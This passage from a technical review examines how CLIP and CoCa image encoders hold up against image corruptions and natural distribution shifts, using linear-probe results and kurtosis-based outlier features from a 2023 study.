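These methods alter the encoder, so the surviving information may be in its earlier layers rather than its final embedding. Another experiment left the encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings, using ten labelled corrupted images per class. This classifier averaged 20.7% accuracy, below the zero-shot accuracy. But on elastic distortion it scored 17.7%, compared with 13.2% for zero-shot classification. For that corruption, at least, the final embedding contains information that the text-based classifier does not use. The low scores on other corruptions are weak evidence that the embedding has lost the information, because ten examples per class are few for learning to separate 1,000 classes.

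### Outlier features and natural-shift robustness

A different internal measurement concerns robustness to natural shifts. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, looked for outlier features, which are components of an embedding with far larger values than the rest. They measured them by kurtosis. For an embedding h with d components, mean m and standard deviation σ,

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-m}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

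Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed components and much higher when a few components are extreme. For example, an embedding with 255 components of +1, 255 of −1 and one of 10 has a kurtosis of about 14.

Crabbé and colleagues compared 39 models, including 16 zero-shot CLIP encoders that are robust to natural shifts. Many of these 16 had a kurtosis well above 3, which indicates outlier features. Supervised ImageNet models and the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, which lack this robustness, had values near 3. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced both kurtosis and effective robustness. The researchers suggest that large, varied training sets produce both the outlier features and the robustness, so the features may be a sign of robustness without causing it.

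Their results for CoCa, a related model trained on image-text pairs, show that kurtosis only roughly tracks effective robustness. After fine-tuning, a CoCa ViT-B/32 had almost no outlier features left, and its kurtosis had dropped from 12.0 to 3.6, close to the value for a normal distribution. Its effective robustness fell only from 24 to 14 points.

Crabbé and colleagues tested the five main natural shifts but no corruptions. Another of their findings gives reason to doubt whether the link extends to noise and blur. They identified the direction in each encoder's embedding space that contributes most to its class scores. In OpenAI's two base-sized Vision Transformers, this direction responded most clearly to the textures "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". Noise and blur alter these fine patterns, so corruptions could disrupt a feature that accompanies robustness to sketches and paintings.

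Comparing zero-shot encoders that have the same architecture and similar clean accuracy would test the link between kurtosis and corruption robustness better than comparing zero-shot encoders with their fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning lowered the effective robustness of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C as well as its accuracy on renditions, so kurtosis could appear to predict corruption robustness merely because fine-tuning changes many properties at once.
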